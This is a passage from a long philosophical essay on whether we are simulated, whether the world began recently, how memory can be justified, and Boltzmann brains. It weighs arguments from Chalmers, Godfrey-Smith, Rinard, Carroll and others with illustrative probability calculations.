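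- Nonsims create more humanlike nonsims than sims, perhaps by restaging history with living people on other planets.
- We are the only humanlike nonsims in the galaxy, and we never create humanlike sims.

Bostrom's first two claims are both on this list. He assumes substrate independence, whereas Chalmers lists its failure as another way the argument's conclusion could be true without your being simulated. Chalmers's approach is fairer to physicalists who hold biological views of consciousness, because they can accept the whole argument and say that the second blocker holds.

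Your credence that you are simulated then depends on how likely you think the blockers are. *A Bayesian Approach to the Simulation Argument* (2020) compares the hypothesis that posthuman civilisations run such simulations with the hypothesis that they don't. If you give each hypothesis 50%, your credence that you are simulated can't be more than 50%, since nobody is simulated if the second is true.

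Published estimates of the chance that we are in a simulation vary widely. Chalmers puts it at "at least 25 percent or so" in *Reality+*, Bostrom suggested about 20% in 2005, and Schwitzgebel puts it at 0.1% to 1%. In *1% Skepticism* (2014), Schwitzgebel gave about 1% to all radically sceptical scenarios together, including the possibility that he was dreaming. Godfrey-Smith doesn't take the simulation hypothesis seriously as a view about our actual situation. He points out that a credence of 25% ought to affect what people do, for example whether they give money to protect places they will never visit.

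Chalmers replies that even Godfrey-Smith should give some credence to the hypothesis. Suppose there is a 10% chance that conscious humanlike sims are possible and a 10% chance that nonsims will create many of them. If the two are independent, there is a 1% chance that most humanlike beings are sims, which is enough to take the idea seriously.

Godfrey-Smith accepts the first 10% but puts the second well below 1%, because someone would have to simulate billions of people in enough detail to include all their hot showers and skateboard crashes. He adds that feasibility and motivation are connected, because a harder project needs a more committed simulator. Godfrey-Smith (2023) also asks why anyone running a research project would simulate a whole world rather than a small part of one for a short time. Chalmers answers that scientists might simulate whole universes with different laws to compare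 them.

Godfrey-Smith is right that no evidence supports the second 10%. If the true figure is one in a million, the product is one in ten million and you can ignore it. But to accept a figure that low, you would have to be very confident about what unknown civilisations would want. Chalmers's example also suggests that simulated people could be by-products of research on something else, so their creators wouldn't need to be particularly interested in hot showers.

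In *The Simulation Argument Reconsidered*, Harris gives a more specific reason for thinking that civilisations would choose not to create sims. A simulation run inside another simulation ultimately uses the computing power of the unsimulated world, which is finite. If the people in a simulation start simulations of their own, they may overload the system, or the people running their simulation may shut it down to protect themselves. So self-preservation gives a civilisation that doesn't know whether it is simulated a reason not to simulate anyone.

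One objection is that people already run terrible risks with the climate and nuclear weapons. Harris answers that those are largely problems of collective action, in which each country can gain by doing what is bad for everyone. But a civilisation that refrains from creating simulations protects itself whatever others do. Cheaper computers wouldn't make creating simulations safe, since people in a simulation can only discover what computing costs in their own world.

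This probably makes *q* smaller, but in the example *q* would have to fall below one in 100,000 before ordinary people were the majority. The simulators could also stop a simulation before its inhabitants learned to build their own. Preston Greene, in earlier work on the same risk, noticed that the reasoning is also unstable. If every civilisation were this cautious, there would be few simulations, so a given civilisation would probably not be in one and would have little to fear.

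### If only brains in vats could live in a simulation

Summers and Arvan base a different blocker on panpsychism and a related theory, panqualityism. Panqualityists hold that qualities such as redness, rather than minds, are found throughout the physical world, whether or not anyone experiences them. Summers and Arvan don't claim that either theory is true, but they argue that if one is, a digital brain may not have experiences like yours.

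Like Godfrey-Smith, Summers and Arvan distinguish realising a process from representing it. A mercury thermometer, which is an analogue device, works by a real physical change, while a digital simulation of it only assigns numbers to that change. They cite evidence that the brain is analogue. The size of a nerve impulse can matter, as well as whether it occurs, and neurons can influence one another at a distance through continuously varying electromagnetic fields. Colours also seem to vary continuously. If experience depends on basic qualities of matter, a brain may have to combine those qualities by working with real physical magnitudes. A computer that only represents those magnitudes with ones and zeros might have no experience, or an incoherent one.

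A posthuman civilisation might use analogue computers instead. Existing ones work with only a few magnitudes, such as voltage and frequency, whereas the particles in a brain also have mass, spin and other properties that might affect experience. Summers and Arvan suspect that a machine that reproduced everything relevant would be a brain. If they are right, someone could live in a simulation only by having a real brain connected to it.

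They think there would be few such brains. People mostly use virtual worlds to be wizards or heroes, not to commute and fall ill, and a player can leave a game when she gets bored, whereas the only apparent way to leave this life is to die. A civilisation that wanted to enslave huge numbers of people in a simulation would probably destroy itself first. *N* would therefore be small, and Bostrom's third claim would be false. They also think an envatted person would be more likely to find herself in a world with magic than in one with our physical laws.

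The step from panpsychism to brains in vats is the weakest part of the argument. A computer is made of matter too, so if panpsychism is true, its particles have the same basic qualities as those in a brain. The question is whether these qualities combine in the right way, and panpsychists have no agreed account of how they combine even in us. Summers and Arvan admit that substrate independence might hold even if panpsychism is true. They need only show that nobody is entitled to assume it, and they have a good case for that.

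The argument also makes the remaining scenario worse, because if you are an envatted brain and digital people feel nothing, you may be the only conscious person in your world. Under simulation realism, your beliefs about tables would still be true, but your belief that your friend is in pain would not. On panqualityism, the simulated grass might lack the greenness you see in it. Summers and Arvan conclude that Chalmers is half right, because "the grass is green" would be true if "green" referred only to the simulation's structure, but false if it referred to the quality.

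Philosophers disagree about whether either theory is physicalist, and so about whether a physicalist can use this argument. Summers and Arvan call both dual-aspect theories, on which the world has a physical side and a qualitative side. If "physical" covers only the properties that physics describes, such as mass and charge, a world could match ours physically but have different qualities, so the theories fail the test of supervenience. If it also covers whatever underlies those properties, the theories can pass. Galen Strawson, a panpsychist, calls himself a physicalist for roughly this reason. But many physicalists require that nothing fundamental is mental. This excludes panpsychism but perhaps not panqualityism, since its qualities can exist without a mind.

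### From most people to you

Weatherson argues in *Are You a Sim?* (2003) that you may be confident you are not simulated even if there are no blockers and most humanlike beings are simulated. Bostrom's argument seems to rely on a general principle that if a fraction *x* of people have some property, and you don't know whether you have it, your credence that you do should be *x*. Weatherson uses an invented property to show that this principle can't be right.

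Suppose that 90% of humanlike beings are simulated. Suppose also that last night you stubbed your toe while watching baseball, drinking vodka and thinking about Bostrom's argument, which almost nobody else has ever done. Weatherson defines a "suman" as either a human who has had this experience or a simulated person who hasn't. Since hardly anyone has had it, nearly 90% of humanlike beings are sumans. You don't know whether you are simulated, so you don't know whether you are a suman. According to the principle, you should be about 90% confident that you are simulated and about 90% confident that you are a suman, so you should be at least about 80% confident that you are both. But you know that you aren't both, because a simulated suman hasn't had the experience and you have.

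Chalmers avoids this contradiction by applying indifference only to beings whose experiences are exactly like yours. All of them have had the experience with the toe, so among them a suman is just a human. Weatherson also objects that your evidence may include more than your experience. If you are human, it might include the fact that light is irritating your eyes. A simulated person has no eyes, so her evidence would then differ from yours, even if she couldn't tell.

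Chalmers replies with an example about zebras. If you know that nine out of ten zoo "zebras" are holograms that look exactly like the real thing, you should be 90% confident that the one you are looking at is a hologram, even if it is real. What you know about the holograms outweighs whatever evidence the real animal gives you. This seems right, but in the example you learn about the holograms from a source you have no reason to doubt, whereas you learn about the number of simulations from the same world you suspect of being simulated.

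Birch (2012), in *On the ‘Simulation Argument’ and Selective Scepticism*, mainly objects that there is no good reason to trust the science of computing while doubting that your hands are physical. Bostrom's argument needs good scientific evidence about how powerful computers can become. It also needs you to have no evidence that your hands are physical rather than simulated, because otherwise you should rely on that evidence and not on indifference. Yet you seem to know at least as much about your own body as about the physical limits of computing.

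Bostrom compares being simulated to having a stretch of DNA with no noticeable effects. If 60% of people have it, you should be 60% confident that you do. Birch changes the example so that only people *without* the DNA are reliably told the correct percentage. If you are told 60%, you can't simply trust that figure, because it may be wrong if you have the DNA. In the same way, if you are simulated, what you have learned about computers may be false.

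A defender might say that the computers outside a simulation must be at least as powerful as those inside it. Birch answers that the simulators only have to make it seem to you that there is a powerful computer inside the simulation, without building one. He allows an exception, based on Elga's work, for a world that contains both an ordinary person and a simulated duplicate with exactly the same evidence. In that world, the ordinary person's scientific beliefs are justified, so the duplicate's are too, and you can trust the science without knowing which of them you are. But he thinks it unlikely that any simulated person has exactly your experiences.

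Chalmers replies that if your evidence about computers is heavily misleading, the most likely explanation is that you are in a simulation, and if it isn't, the original argument applies. The first claim is doubtful, because evidence can also be misleading when scientists have made a mistake or when you are in some other sceptical scenario. Simulation realism gives Chalmers a better reply, at least for thorough simulations. If it is true, your hands and computers are equally real whether or not you are simulated, so you can trust your evidence about both and still wonder what underlies them.

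Schwarz, in *Are we living in a computer simulation?*, thinks that even this leaves out an important principle of our scientific methods, that we shouldn't believe in extra layers of reality without need. He can't rule out that the café where he is writing is full of angels made of ectoplasm that don't interact with ordinary matter, but he gives the idea negligible credence, and he treats a computer underlying the café the same way. He therefore rejects self-locating indifference. He admits that this begs the question against anyone who believes we are simulated, and that Chalmers's position may be coherent.

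Another version of the argument starts from how likely various worlds were before you had any evidence, and it needs neither exact duplicates nor selective doubt. Imagine a world with one original human history and nine simulated ones, all different in their details. A person somewhere in this world is looking at a cracked blue mug with a cactus in it. Nothing about the mug makes it more likely to be in the original history than in any one of the simulations, so there are ten equally likely possibilities, and the person is simulated in nine of them.

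Now suppose you have such a mug and are 20% confident that you live in an original history whose people will run nine simulations. Each of the nine other possibilities was just as likely beforehand and fits your evidence just as well, so you should give each of them 20% too. That adds up to 200%, which is impossible, so you have to lower the first figure. This holds even though none of your descendants' simulations will contain your mug, because the other possibilities put you and the mug in somebody else's simulation.

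This answers Birch better than Chalmers's reply does, because it doesn't depend on believing one part of science while doubting another. But there is no clear rule for judging which worlds are similar enough to be equally likely beforehand. There is also a problem with large numbers. If science showed that simulated minds were impossible, a sceptic could still imagine a vast civilisation that simulates a trillion worlds in which science seems to show this. If every simulated world counted separately, almost no finding could convince you that you weren't in one of them. A defender can avoid this by comparing only worlds with the same number of observers, as in the example of the mug, but the argument then has no bearing on how likely it is that simulations exist at all.

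### Which belief should give way

In this limited form, the argument shows that you can't be confident all at once that simulated people can be conscious, that they vastly outnumber ordinary people, and that you are not simulated. It doesn't show which of these beliefs to give up.

The simulation argument is not a good reason to doubt the external world. It relies on what we have learned from that world about brains and computers, and if simulation realism is true, most of your everyday beliefs would still be true even if you were simulated. The argument supports at most a limited doubt about what the world is ultimately made of.

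Nor does it show that substrate independence is false. Suppose you give a 50% chance to substrate independence and, independently, a 50% chance that civilisations would create huge numbers of conscious sims if they could. If you were certain that you weren't simulated, you would have to rule out nearly all of the 25% chance that both are true. Your credence in each would then fall from 50% to about 33%. A physicalist who wants to reject only substrate independence needs evidence about brains, such as Godfrey-Smith's oscillations. Even the drop to 33% depends on certainty that she isn't simulated, which she can't assume because the argument calls it into question.

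## Apparent memories as evidence against recent creation

A simulated person may have lived through everything she remembers. The recent-creation hypothesis threatens your past more, because if the world began five minutes ago, there was almost nothing for you to live through. You seem to remember much more than five minutes, but when Russell proposed the hypothesis in *The Analysis of Mind* (1921), he explained why such memories don't refute it.

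Russell's reason is that everything that makes up a memory belief exists now. When you remember breakfast, you may have an image of the kitchen, a feeling of familiarity and a belief that this happened. These all occur while you are remembering, after the breakfast is over. He added that no event at one time logically requires an event at another time, so your images and beliefs could be just as they are even if there had been no breakfast, or no past at all. He didn't take the hypothesis seriously, and used it only to work out what memory consists of.

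Russell had once held a view that would have blocked this reasoning. Baldwin (2001), in *Russell on Memory*, explains that in 1912 Russell took memory to be a direct relation between a person and the past event itself. On that view the breakfast is part of your remembering it, so part of the memory lies in the past. By 1913 Russell was sure of this direct contact only for about the last thirty seconds. Baldwin points out that this would be enough to show that the world didn't begin thirty seconds ago, but not that it is any older.

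A physicalist who takes memories to be traces in the brain can't return to the 1912 view. If, as the experiments on mice suggest, an apparent memory depends on the present state of the brain, an identical state with a different origin would produce the same images and reports. She can insist that only a trace with the right cause counts as a memory, but she can't tell whether her own traces have that cause, just as a doctor who sees only the skin can't tell sunburn from an identical burn from a lamp.

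### Is the hypothesis coherent?

Some philosophers have tried to show that the hypothesis of recent creation contradicts itself, in which case nobody would need evidence against it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemology of Memory* sets out an argument by Norman Malcolm and Sydney Shoemaker. They argue that we know how to make statements in the past tense, and that nobody could have this skill if most of their past-tense statements were false. Similarly, if Elmer calls toasters, clouds and orange things "rabbits", we should conclude that he means something else by the word, not that he has many false beliefs about rabbits. Malcolm and Shoemaker conclude that most of what we sincerely say about the past is true, and so the world is more than five minutes old.

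The problem is the claim that we have the skill of using the past tense correctly. Your evidence for this is that you seem to remember doing so, but if the world is five minutes old, nearly all of those apparent memories are false.

Baldwin builds a related argument on Russell's later theory that the meaning of a memory image depends on its causes and effects. If there had been no past, your images would represent nothing, so a sceptic who grants that your memories mean something has granted that there was a past. This resembles Putnam's argument about the vat and leaves a similar worry. But Russell's hypothesis allows for a past, though a very short one. And you still wouldn't have had a wedding if your apparent memory of it were meaningless rather than false.

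James Cornman replied to Malcolm that the hypothesis describes a real possibility. *On remembering an unreal past* (*Analysis*, 1966) examines both men's arguments and concludes that there can't be both apparent memories and records of the same events if those events never happened. If a record must come from the event it records, as a footprint must come from a foot, this conclusion is true but doesn't rule out a world full of things that only look like records. If looking like a record is enough, it is hard to see a contradiction. A physicalist will think of a fossil as an arrangement of minerals, and that arrangement, even together with a matching arrangement of synapses in someone's head, doesn't logically require that a dinosaur ever existed.

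The word "remember" can make recent creation look easier to refute than it is. Most philosophers hold that you can remember that something happened only if it did happen, and many add that you must know it happened. So if you remember your wedding, there was a wedding. But people can seem to remember things that didn't happen, as George IV did when he seemed to remember fighting at Waterloo. Frise notes in *Epistemological Problems of Memory* that if remembering is a kind of knowing, whether you are remembering depends on the memory's accuracy as well as the mechanisms that produced it. So you can't tell by inspecting a memory whether you are remembering or only seeming to.

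A person can also remember something without seeming to remember it. In an example by C. B. Martin and Max Deutscher, a painter produces a detailed farmyard scene that he believes he made up but actually saw as a child. So the evidence you can use against recent creation is apparent memory, which George IV had and the painter lacked.

That evidence includes more than scenes you can picture. Moon, in *Skepticism and Memory*, observes that you know the name of your home town without recalling when you learned it. A demon who only planted false recollections in you would not affect this kind of knowledge. Russell's hypothesis extends further, because your stored beliefs would be as new as your recollections.

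### Defending memory without relying on it

If you defend your memory by citing times it was right, such as a history exam you passed, you are relying on memory to know about the exam. You could reply that the sceptic also relies on memory to know about the times it failed. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, this shows only that memory supports some beliefs, including the belief that it makes mistakes.

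Richard Fumerton's example of a community that trusts a fortune-telling eight ball makes the same point. Someone asks the ball whether it is reliable, and the answer is "No". The believers can object that this argument against the ball relies on the ball's own answer, but they still have a problem.

In *The Reliability of Memory*, Hasan defends an argument meant to avoid the circle. It develops an idea that the economist Roy Harrod published in 1942. Suppose you see a flash of lightning and expect it to end at once, because you remember lightning doing so, and it does. The expectation and the outcome both fall within the specious present, the short stretch of time you experience as now, so you don't have to remember what you expected. Because countless other things could have happened instead, Harrod took the success as strong evidence that memory is informative.

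Robert Coburn objected in 1960 that Harrod's argument can give even more support to a hypothesis on which your memory is wrong. Harrod held that the longer a pattern has lasted, the more likely it is to continue for another moment. Suppose you hear a sound and seem to remember that it has gone on continuously for several minutes. On a rival hypothesis, it started thirty seconds ago, after ten hours of going on and off at ten-minute intervals. That pattern would have lasted far longer than the one you remember, so by Harrod's rule, hearing the sound now supports the hypothesis that your memory is mistaken.

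Hasan answers by treating the apparent memory as part of what needs explaining. Coburn's pattern explains why you hear the sound, but not why you hear just what you seem to remember. The improved argument runs:

1. I seem to remember hearing crickets for some time, up to now.
2. Of all the experiences I could be having, I am having the one I should expect if that memory is correct.
3. The best explanation is that the memory is correct, and not by luck.
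4. So my apparent memories in general are likely to be correct.

The last step generalises from a single case. Hasan defends it with the example of Raymond, who correctly tells you that the number you are thinking of is 801,044,193. After one success like that, you have some reason to think he would have been right about another number too. Hasan also argues that rival explanations are more complicated. If some hidden cause produced both the memory and the matching experience, it would need a separate link to each. On the ordinary explanation, your past experience caused the memory, and the crickets carried on.

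Moon thinks a single success gives memory very little support, and that using a second success requires remembering the first. He thinks every defence of memory is either too simple to justify trusting memory or too complicated to follow without relying on it. Hasan admits that the support may be modest, but says that even slight support would be an achievement for someone trying to bootstrap his way to trusting memory.

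Even if we grant Hasan his millimetre, it is of little use against Russell's hypothesis that the world began five minutes ago. On that hypothesis, your memory of the crickets chirping for the last four minutes is still correct. A song from your childhood is a better test, because you seem to remember how it continues and then hear it continue that way. But a world that began with everything in place would contain both the recording and your apparent memory of it, and the two would match. Hasan can fairly object that this hypothesis assumes the match instead of explaining it. To say how serious a fault that is, he would need to say how improbable the match would be in a new world.

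Other philosophers appeal to the agreement among memories. Richard Brandt argued in 1955 that we have a large body of beliefs about the past that fit together and fit our present experience, and that the only acceptable explanation is that most of them are true. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that you can't have so many beliefs in mind at once, so you need memory to survey them. Russell's hypothesis is another explanation, as are the hypotheses that the world is six minutes old and that the world is ancient but its inhabitants are new. Brandt's explanation has to be better than all of these together.

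Frise notes that agreement among your beliefs might strengthen a justification they already have, even if it can't create one. If several witnesses in court independently tell the same unlikely story, they are probably telling the truth, because false stories would rarely agree by chance. But their agreement is no evidence that the story is true if one person wrote all their statements. Similarly, whether agreement among your memories counts against recent creation depends on what would have produced them.

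*Forgetting memory skepticism* (Frise and McCain 2020) defends the narrower claim that memory tends to deliver true beliefs if the beliefs it received were true. They argue that a memory that worked well enough to give us beliefs but turned true ones into false ones would need some peculiar extra mechanism, just as a refrigerator would if it kept only cauliflower cool. This is a reasonable argument about how memory works, but Frise and McCain concede that it doesn't rule out Russell's hypothesis, because a perfectly good memory could have started out with false beliefs.

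Sven Bernecker suggests that you can know about the past without ruling out Russell's hypothesis. A table counts as flat even though it looks bumpy under a microscope, because bumps that small are normally irrelevant. In the same way, you might know that Plato taught Aristotle if you can rule out the relevant alternatives, such as Socrates being Aristotle's only teacher. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that it would be odd to know this without knowing that there was a past.

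### How probable your memories would be in a new world

The general hypothesis of recent creation is that you came into existence a short time ago, with no restriction on which apparent memories you started with. It covers Russell's version, the six-minute version and all the others. Many more arrangements of a brain would give you no apparent memories, or jumbled ones, than would give you memories of a connected life. If they were jumbled, you might seem to remember two different childhoods, or a wedding that took place before you were born.

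Suppose the probability of having apparent memories of a coherent life is one in a billion given recent creation and 90% given an ordinary past. The likelihood ratio is then 900 million to one in favour of an ordinary past. If you initially thought the two hypotheses equally probable, your credence in recent creation should fall to about one in 900 million. These figures are invented, but they illustrate how apparent memories could be strong evidence against recent creation even though each memory could exist without the event it seems to record.

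The sceptic will probably reply that she meant a new world with *exactly these* memories, not just any memories. This tailored hypothesis predicts your memories with certainty, and an ordinary past doesn't, because you could have led a different life. Suppose there are a trillion possible coherent sets of memories, all equally probable given an ordinary past, and likewise given recent creation with no particular memories specified. The likelihood ratio then favours the tailored hypothesis over an ordinary past by more than a trillion to one.

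But the tailored hypothesis is also much less probable to begin with. Before you take your memories into account, you have no more reason to expect a new world with this set than one with any other coherent set, and far more reason to expect a jumble. If *R* is recent creation and *M* is your exact set of memories, then

P(*R* and *M*) = P(*R*) × P(*M* given *R*)

The second factor on the right is the improbability that the sceptic hoped to avoid. She has moved it from the likelihood to the prior, the probability of a hypothesis before you consider the evidence.

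| Hypothesis | Prior | Probability of exactly your memories | Prior × probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| An ordinary past | 0.5 | 9 × 10⁻¹³ | 4.5 × 10⁻¹³ |
| Recent creation, memories left open | 0.5 | 10⁻²¹ | 5 × 10⁻²² |
| Recent creation with exactly your memories | 5 × 10⁻²² | 1 | 5 × 10⁻²² |

The last two rows describe the same possibility in two ways, so adding them together would count it twice. On either description, an ordinary past is favored by 900 million to one. People reason the same way about lotteries. If Ann wins, the hypothesis that someone rigged the draw for her predicts the result perfectly. But a similar hypothesis would fit any other winner equally well, so people don't conclude from a win alone that the draw was rigged.

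A sceptic might object that she doesn't need to list your memories, because she can say in one short sentence that the world began five minutes ago exactly as an ordinary history would have left it. The sentence is short because it refers to a whole history instead of giving the details. If nothing made the new world match that history, the sentence still describes one starting arrangement among an enormous number, and being easy to describe doesn't make that arrangement more probable.

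But something might have made the new world match the apparent memories in it. Rinard's *Reasoning one's Way out of Skepticism* describes a brain in a vat whose creators have the resources to keep it in existence for only one minute. They want to simulate a typical human experience, so they give the brain false memories of a normal past. Their aim explains why the memories are realistic, so the improbability of a coherent life in a new world no longer counts against the hypothesis.

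Causes like this also change the result for recent creation in general. Suppose you again start with 50% credence in recent creation, but assign 1% of that share to makers who want realistic memories and succeed 90% of the time. When you take your memories into account, your credence in recent creation falls only to about 1%, nearly all of it in such makers. Your memories can't reduce it further, because memories of a coherent life are about as likely if such makers created you as if you had an ordinary past. This limit might apply to simulations, since their builders could want realistic memories, but it doesn't apply to creation by chance.

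The sceptic's argument, as Rinard states it, assumes that your apparent memories support a normal past and the one-minute brain equally, and that neither hypothesis is more credible before you consider those memories. If the creators are skilled enough, the first assumption is true or nearly so. Anyone who rejects the argument on these grounds therefore has to reject the second assumption, by showing that such creators are improbable without relying on what you remember.

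The weakest part of the calculation is its priors. Nobody knows how new worlds begin, so the assumption that coherent memories would be rare among them is a guess. The 50% prior for an ordinary past was also generous, because a universe with a long history in which brains evolve is only one of the ways things might have been. In its favour, an ordinary past explains all your memories with one general fact, that experiences leave traces. The calculation shows that the sceptic gains nothing by adding your memories to her hypothesis, but it doesn't settle what the priors should be.

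### Doubting what you thought a moment ago

Following that calculation took time, and when you reached the last column of the table, you were relying on your memory of what the first one meant. Godfrey-Smith thinks philosophers who doubt the external world tend to overlook this reliance on memory. They suspend belief in the ordinary things around them, go through some arguments, get coffee and go back to work. But if they doubt everything around them, they should be equally ready to doubt that they spent the morning on those arguments, or that they reasoned correctly a few seconds ago.

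That leaves about half a second of impressions, apparent memories and unfinished trains of thought. If you were adding numbers, you can't be sure that you carried the 2. The philosopher George Santayana called this the "solipsism of the present moment". Godfrey-Smith doesn't think it shows that the sceptic is wrong. He concludes that you can't start from what is undeniably apparent to you and reason your way back to common sense, unless you find something like the idea of God from which Descartes hoped to prove the rest.

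Rinard uses a similar thought to argue that you should reject scepticism. She begins with someone who accepts the usual argument that we have no knowledge of the external world, or even justified beliefs about it.

1. An exactly parallel argument applies to the past, so this person should accept scepticism about the past as well.
2. Complex reasoning has more steps than anyone can hold in mind at once, so by the end you have to trust your memory that you went through the earlier ones.
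3. If you aren't justified in trusting your memory, you aren't justified in believing the conclusion of complex reasoning.
4. The argument that leads to this result is itself complex.

The sceptic ends up believing something while also believing that she shouldn't believe it, which is irrational. Rinard supports step 3 with the case of Candace, who works carefully through a long proof. By the end she has only an apparent memory of having done so, and then she learns that she has taken a drug that often causes false memories. It seems she should stop believing the conclusion, even though her proof was good. Rinard also argues that suspending judgement about scepticism is irrational. Since she thinks there is always some rational attitude, she concludes that you should believe scepticism is false.

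Satta's *Reasoning One's Way Back into Skepticism* offers the sceptic three replies. She can deny that we have knowledge but allow that we have justified beliefs, including beliefs about the past, which lets her still trust her reasoning. She can say that she cares about having accurate beliefs, and ask why she should be rational if she has no reason to think that will help her have them. Or she can treat suspending judgement as the position that needs no defence. The first reply is good, but it makes her a much milder sceptic, because recent creation loses most of what made it alarming if she is justified in believing that she existed yesterday.

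Godfrey-Smith and Rinard agree about how far the doubt spreads but disagree about what follows. Godfrey-Smith seems right that reasoning can't restore your trust in reasoning once you have lost it. Rinard's argument is itself complex, so a person who had given up complex reasoning couldn't use it. The argument also doesn't show that the world is old, since a world could be one second old even if nobody in it could rationally believe so. But the sceptic's argument was about what we are justified in believing, and on that Rinard has a fair point, because a sceptic who wants to persuade you has to let you rely on your memory of her premises.

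How much this helps a physicalist depends on how recent the creation is supposed to be. If the world began five minutes ago, her memory of the last five minutes is as reliable as ever, and she has had time to compare the hypotheses, provided that she came into existence able to do arithmetic correctly. If the world began half a second ago, she hasn't had time to compare anything. She can't rule out that hypothesis by reasoning, though she also hasn't had time to be persuaded of it by an argument.

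## Memories in a brain formed by chance

The calculation about recent creation depended on a guess about how new worlds begin. For Boltzmann brains, we have a physical account of how they form by chance. Since nobody designs them, nothing makes their apparent memories realistic. Your memories should therefore be stronger evidence against this kind of recent creation than against any other, but some theories predict so many Boltzmann brains that a vast number would have exactly your apparent memories.

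### Why physicists expect them

The prediction depends on entropy, which measures how many microscopic arrangements of a system look the same on a large scale. If there are *W* such arrangements, the entropy is

*S* = *k* log *W*

where *k* is a constant. Far more arrangements of the molecules in a room look like evenly spread air than like air packed into one corner, so evenly spread air has the higher entropy. Entropy tends to rise because there are so many more high-entropy arrangements for a system to move into. This is the second law of thermodynamics, and it has exceptions. In units where *k* is 1, the probability that chance lowers the entropy by Δ*S* is proportional to *e*^(−Δ*S*), so large drops are enormously rarer than small ones.

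In the 1890s Boltzmann suggested that the universe as a whole might be in equilibrium, the state of highest entropy, and that our part of it is a chance fluctuation. Sean Carroll's *Why Boltzmann Brains Are Bad* (2017) recounts two objections to this idea. Arthur Eddington pointed out in 1931 that a fluctuation just large enough to contain some physicists is far more probable than one that contains a galaxy. Richard Feynman told his students that if our world were a fluctuation, we should find disorder wherever we hadn't yet looked. We keep finding order, so he concluded that the universe started with very low entropy, an assumption now called the Past Hypothesis.

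The problem returned after 1998, when astronomers found that the expansion of the universe is speeding up. The simplest explanation is that empty space has a constant energy. If so, matter will thin out until space is almost empty, but its temperature will stay slightly above absolute zero for ever. The result is much like Boltzmann's universe, and it seems to follow from the standard cosmological model, ΛCDM, without speculation about other universes.

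Carroll estimates how many brains would form by chance. He assumes that a working brain needs at least a gram or so of matter. Assembling that much would use up about 10⁶⁶ of the very cold particles that fill the empty space. This would lower the entropy by about 10⁶⁶, so brains would form at a rate of roughly *e*^(−10⁶⁶). He then compares two imaginary universes, each as big as the observable part of ours.

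| | Lasts about as long as ours has so far | Lasts *e*^(10¹²²) seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary observers | Between 10¹¹ and 10¹²⁴ | Between 10¹¹ and 10¹²⁴ |
| Boltzmann brains | Almost certainly none | About *e*^(10¹²²) |

These numbers are so lopsided that it hardly matters how you define a brain or whether you measure time in seconds or centuries. The important questions are whether such fluctuations happen at all and whether the universe lasts long enough for them.

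Physicists disagree about both. Carroll and two colleagues have argued that empty space will settle into an unchanging quantum state, so no brains will form. Their argument depends on a disputed interpretation of quantum mechanics, and it may fail if a finite number of states can describe everything, because such a system never quite settles. Empty space might also decay into a different state before any brains appear. *Gauge symmetry and the arrow of time* (2025) argues that gravity changes the count, because brains are clumps of matter and clumps are more likely where gravity has already gathered matter into stars and planets. The comparison is even harder in a multiverse. *A gentle introduction to the cosmological multiverse* (2026) describes a universe with a few normal observers and infinitely many Boltzmann brains, and discusses them alongside the "measure problem" of how to compare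 infinite populations.

Cosmologists use Boltzmann brains to test their theories. *Toward a Phenomenologically Acceptable Quantum Cyclic Universe* (2026) proposes a universe that repeats the same cycle forever, and limits the length of the cycle so that ordinary observers outnumber Boltzmann brains.

### Reasoning backwards from the present

Another argument for the same conclusion doesn't depend on the far future. Suppose you find a half-melted ice cube in a glass. Statistically, it will probably be more melted in ten minutes. But the basic laws of motion work equally well in both directions of time, so the same reasoning applied backwards implies that it was probably more melted ten minutes ago and that the ice formed by chance. You don't believe this, because you think someone took the ice from a freezer. *The Thermodynamic Arrow* makes the general point that the statistics that explain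 why entropy doesn't fall towards the future also make it mysterious that entropy was lower in the past.

Rovelli and Wolpert (2024), in *Why you do not need to worry about the standard argument*, set out the argument for Boltzmann brains. It takes as given the laws of physics and everything you can observe now, including your apparent memories and all the world's records, and treats every history that fits both as equally probable. In most of these histories, entropy was higher in the past than it is now, just as it will be higher in the future. The present is then the low point of a fluctuation, and your memories formed by chance. An ordered past is much less probable on these assumptions, because it requires an early universe with even lower entropy than the present, which is less likely to arise by chance.

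Carroll argues that if you start from equilibrium, chance is a likelier source of brains than evolution. Evolution needs a planet and a sun, which are themselves far from equilibrium, and a single brain is enormously more probable than a biosphere in which brains can evolve.

He also gives a physical version of Russell's point that you can seem to remember an event that never happened. Under the known laws of physics, what a system does next depends only on its present state. A brain that formed by chance with an apparent memory of a birthday party would therefore think and act as if it had been at the party, although there is no reason to think the party took place.

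### Does the belief destroy its own evidence?

Carroll imagines a scientist who tries to test whether they are part of a fluctuation. The scientist points a radio telescope at the faint radiation left over from the Big Bang, waits a moment and looks again. The radiation is still there, though it should have vanished if it had come together by chance. A colleague replies that in a universe dominated by fluctuations, nearly everyone who seems to remember making this check is a fluctuation.

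The colleague compares the scientist only with observers who have all the same data, and Carroll thinks this is the right comparison. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a trillion intelligent creatures live on Jupiter. If you treated yourself as a random choice from all the intelligent beings in the solar system, the fact that you are human would make you more than 99% sure that the creatures don't exist, even though nobody had looked. You avoid this mistake by considering only observers with your data. But in a universe dominated by fluctuations, almost all observers with your data are fluctuations.

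Carroll objects that you couldn't have good reason to believe in such a universe. You would believe in it because of telescope observations, experiments and calculations that you remember. If the theory is true, those memories probably came together by chance, so you have no reason to trust them or the theory. Carroll calls such a theory cognitively unstable, meaning that it can't be both true and justifiably believed. He concludes that we should give it a prior probability of zero, or very close to it, and look for a better theory. He admits that this argument isn't evidence against the theory, and that we might really be fluctuations with false memories.

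That admission limits the argument. Learning that a clock shows random times removes your reason to think that it is 8:17 without giving you a reason to think that it isn't. In *Bayes Keeps Boltzmann Brains at Bay*, Page (2017) thinks that scientists don't need a special rule against unstable theories, because the ordinary rules of probability already count against this one.

Elga (2025), in *Boltzmann brains and cognitive instability*, argues that there is no instability. He considers an argument that seems to undermine both the belief that you are a Boltzmann brain and the belief that you aren't. If you think you are one, you should distrust your evidence for thinking so. If you think you aren't, you should trust your evidence, conclude that the universe is full of Boltzmann brains, and then decide that you are probably one.

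He compares this to a case about a pill. You take what you believe is an aspirin, then read the bottle. The label says that the pills are Labelscramble, a drug that makes people hallucinate random drug descriptions on pill bottles. If you took the drug, what you read is worthless as a description of the bottle. If you didn't, you can trust your eyes, and they tell you that you did. But what you should conclude depends on what you believed beforehand:

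- Suppose you were certain that the bottle was correctly labelled and that nothing except Labelscramble could affect your sight. You would never have seen those words without taking the drug, so you took it.
- Suppose many things could have gone wrong, such as a different drug, a labelling error or an eye problem, and each was about equally likely to produce those words. You should be confident that something has gone wrong, but not that you took Labelscramble.
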